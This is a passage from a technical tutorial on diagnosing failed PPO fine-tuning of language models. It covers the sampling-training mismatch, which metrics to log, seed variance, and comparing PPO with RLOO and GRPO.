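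The standard correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the sampling program, capping that ratio at an upper limit. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilises training. Other options are to use higher numerical precision or to make both programs send tokens through the same parts of the network. Before choosing one, a team can run a few hundred sampled answers through both programs with identical weights and compare the token probabilities. The largest differences matter more than the average, which can be small even when some tokens differ greatly.

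### What to record during training

Reward and loss curves aren't enough. In the PPO run that Zheng and colleagues saw collapse, both looked healthy while people and GPT-4 judged the answers to be getting worse. The policy's answers had become longer and more predictable, and its KL distance had grown. These measurements help to identify a fault in PPO:

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
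|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Zero or below after warm-up | The value model adds noise |
| Average advantage at each token position | Clearly above zero for early tokens | The value model underrates unfinished answers |
| Clip fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the limits | Rises sharply during each batch | Too many or too large updates |
| Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are | Sudden fall | The policy is settling on a few patterns, through a fault in PPO or reward hacking |
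| Entropy | Sudden rise, with garbled answers | Updates are damaging the policy |

A team should compute explained variance from the reward that actually followed, because the value model's training target can include the model's own predictions, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. For comparison, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports final explained variance of 0.79 and 0.76 for two models that learned to use tools.

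Explained variance also misses a constant error. If every prediction is two points too low, the variance of the errors doesn't change. The average advantage does reveal such an error, because it should be close to zero at every position if the value model is accurate. The team has to record this average before normalising the advantages, because normalisation would remove an overall shift.

Repeating the run with different random seeds shows whether the drop was partly bad luck. Suppose a team trains three policies and people compare each with the starting model 1,300 times. If the policies were equally good, the best and worst win rates would differ by more than about 4.6 points only 5% of the time. A larger gap suggests unstable training. If all three do equally badly, the cause is something the runs share, which could be the reward model or a bug.

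### Training without a value model

The most informative test is to train again with a method that has no value model, such as GRPO or RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). In RLOO, the advantage of answer $i$ among $K$ answers to the same prompt is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, RLOO subtracts the average of the other three scores from each one, giving advantages of −2.7, −1.3, 0 and 4. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO subtracts the average of all four scores instead. RLOO is the cleaner test, because GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation changes how strongly a given $\beta$ acts.

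To test PPO itself, the team should compare RLOO and PPO policies trained with the same reward model, prompts and starting model. As with best-of-n, the policies compared should have the same average proxy reward. If people like the RLOO policy but dislike the PPO one, the value model or PPO's settings are probably at fault. If they dislike both, the problem is more likely to be the reward model or the evaluation, though both runs could also share a mismatch between sampling and training. If neither run raises the proxy reward, the team should check reward variance, the learning rate and the code that both methods use.

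If only the RLOO run fails to raise the proxy reward, that doesn't show PPO was working properly, because some tasks suit one method better. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, PPO solved 31% of Sokoban puzzles and GRPO solved 16%, but they were almost equal on mathematics, at 37% and 38%.

In the invented run from earlier sections, best-of-16 did well but PPO made the policy worse, and either the reward model or faulty updates could have been the cause. Suppose the team now trains a policy with RLOO until it reaches the same proxy reward. If it wins about 45% of comparisons with the starting model, as the PPO policy did, the value model probably isn't the cause. If it wins 55%, the team should pretrain the value model and run PPO again before paying for new preference data.
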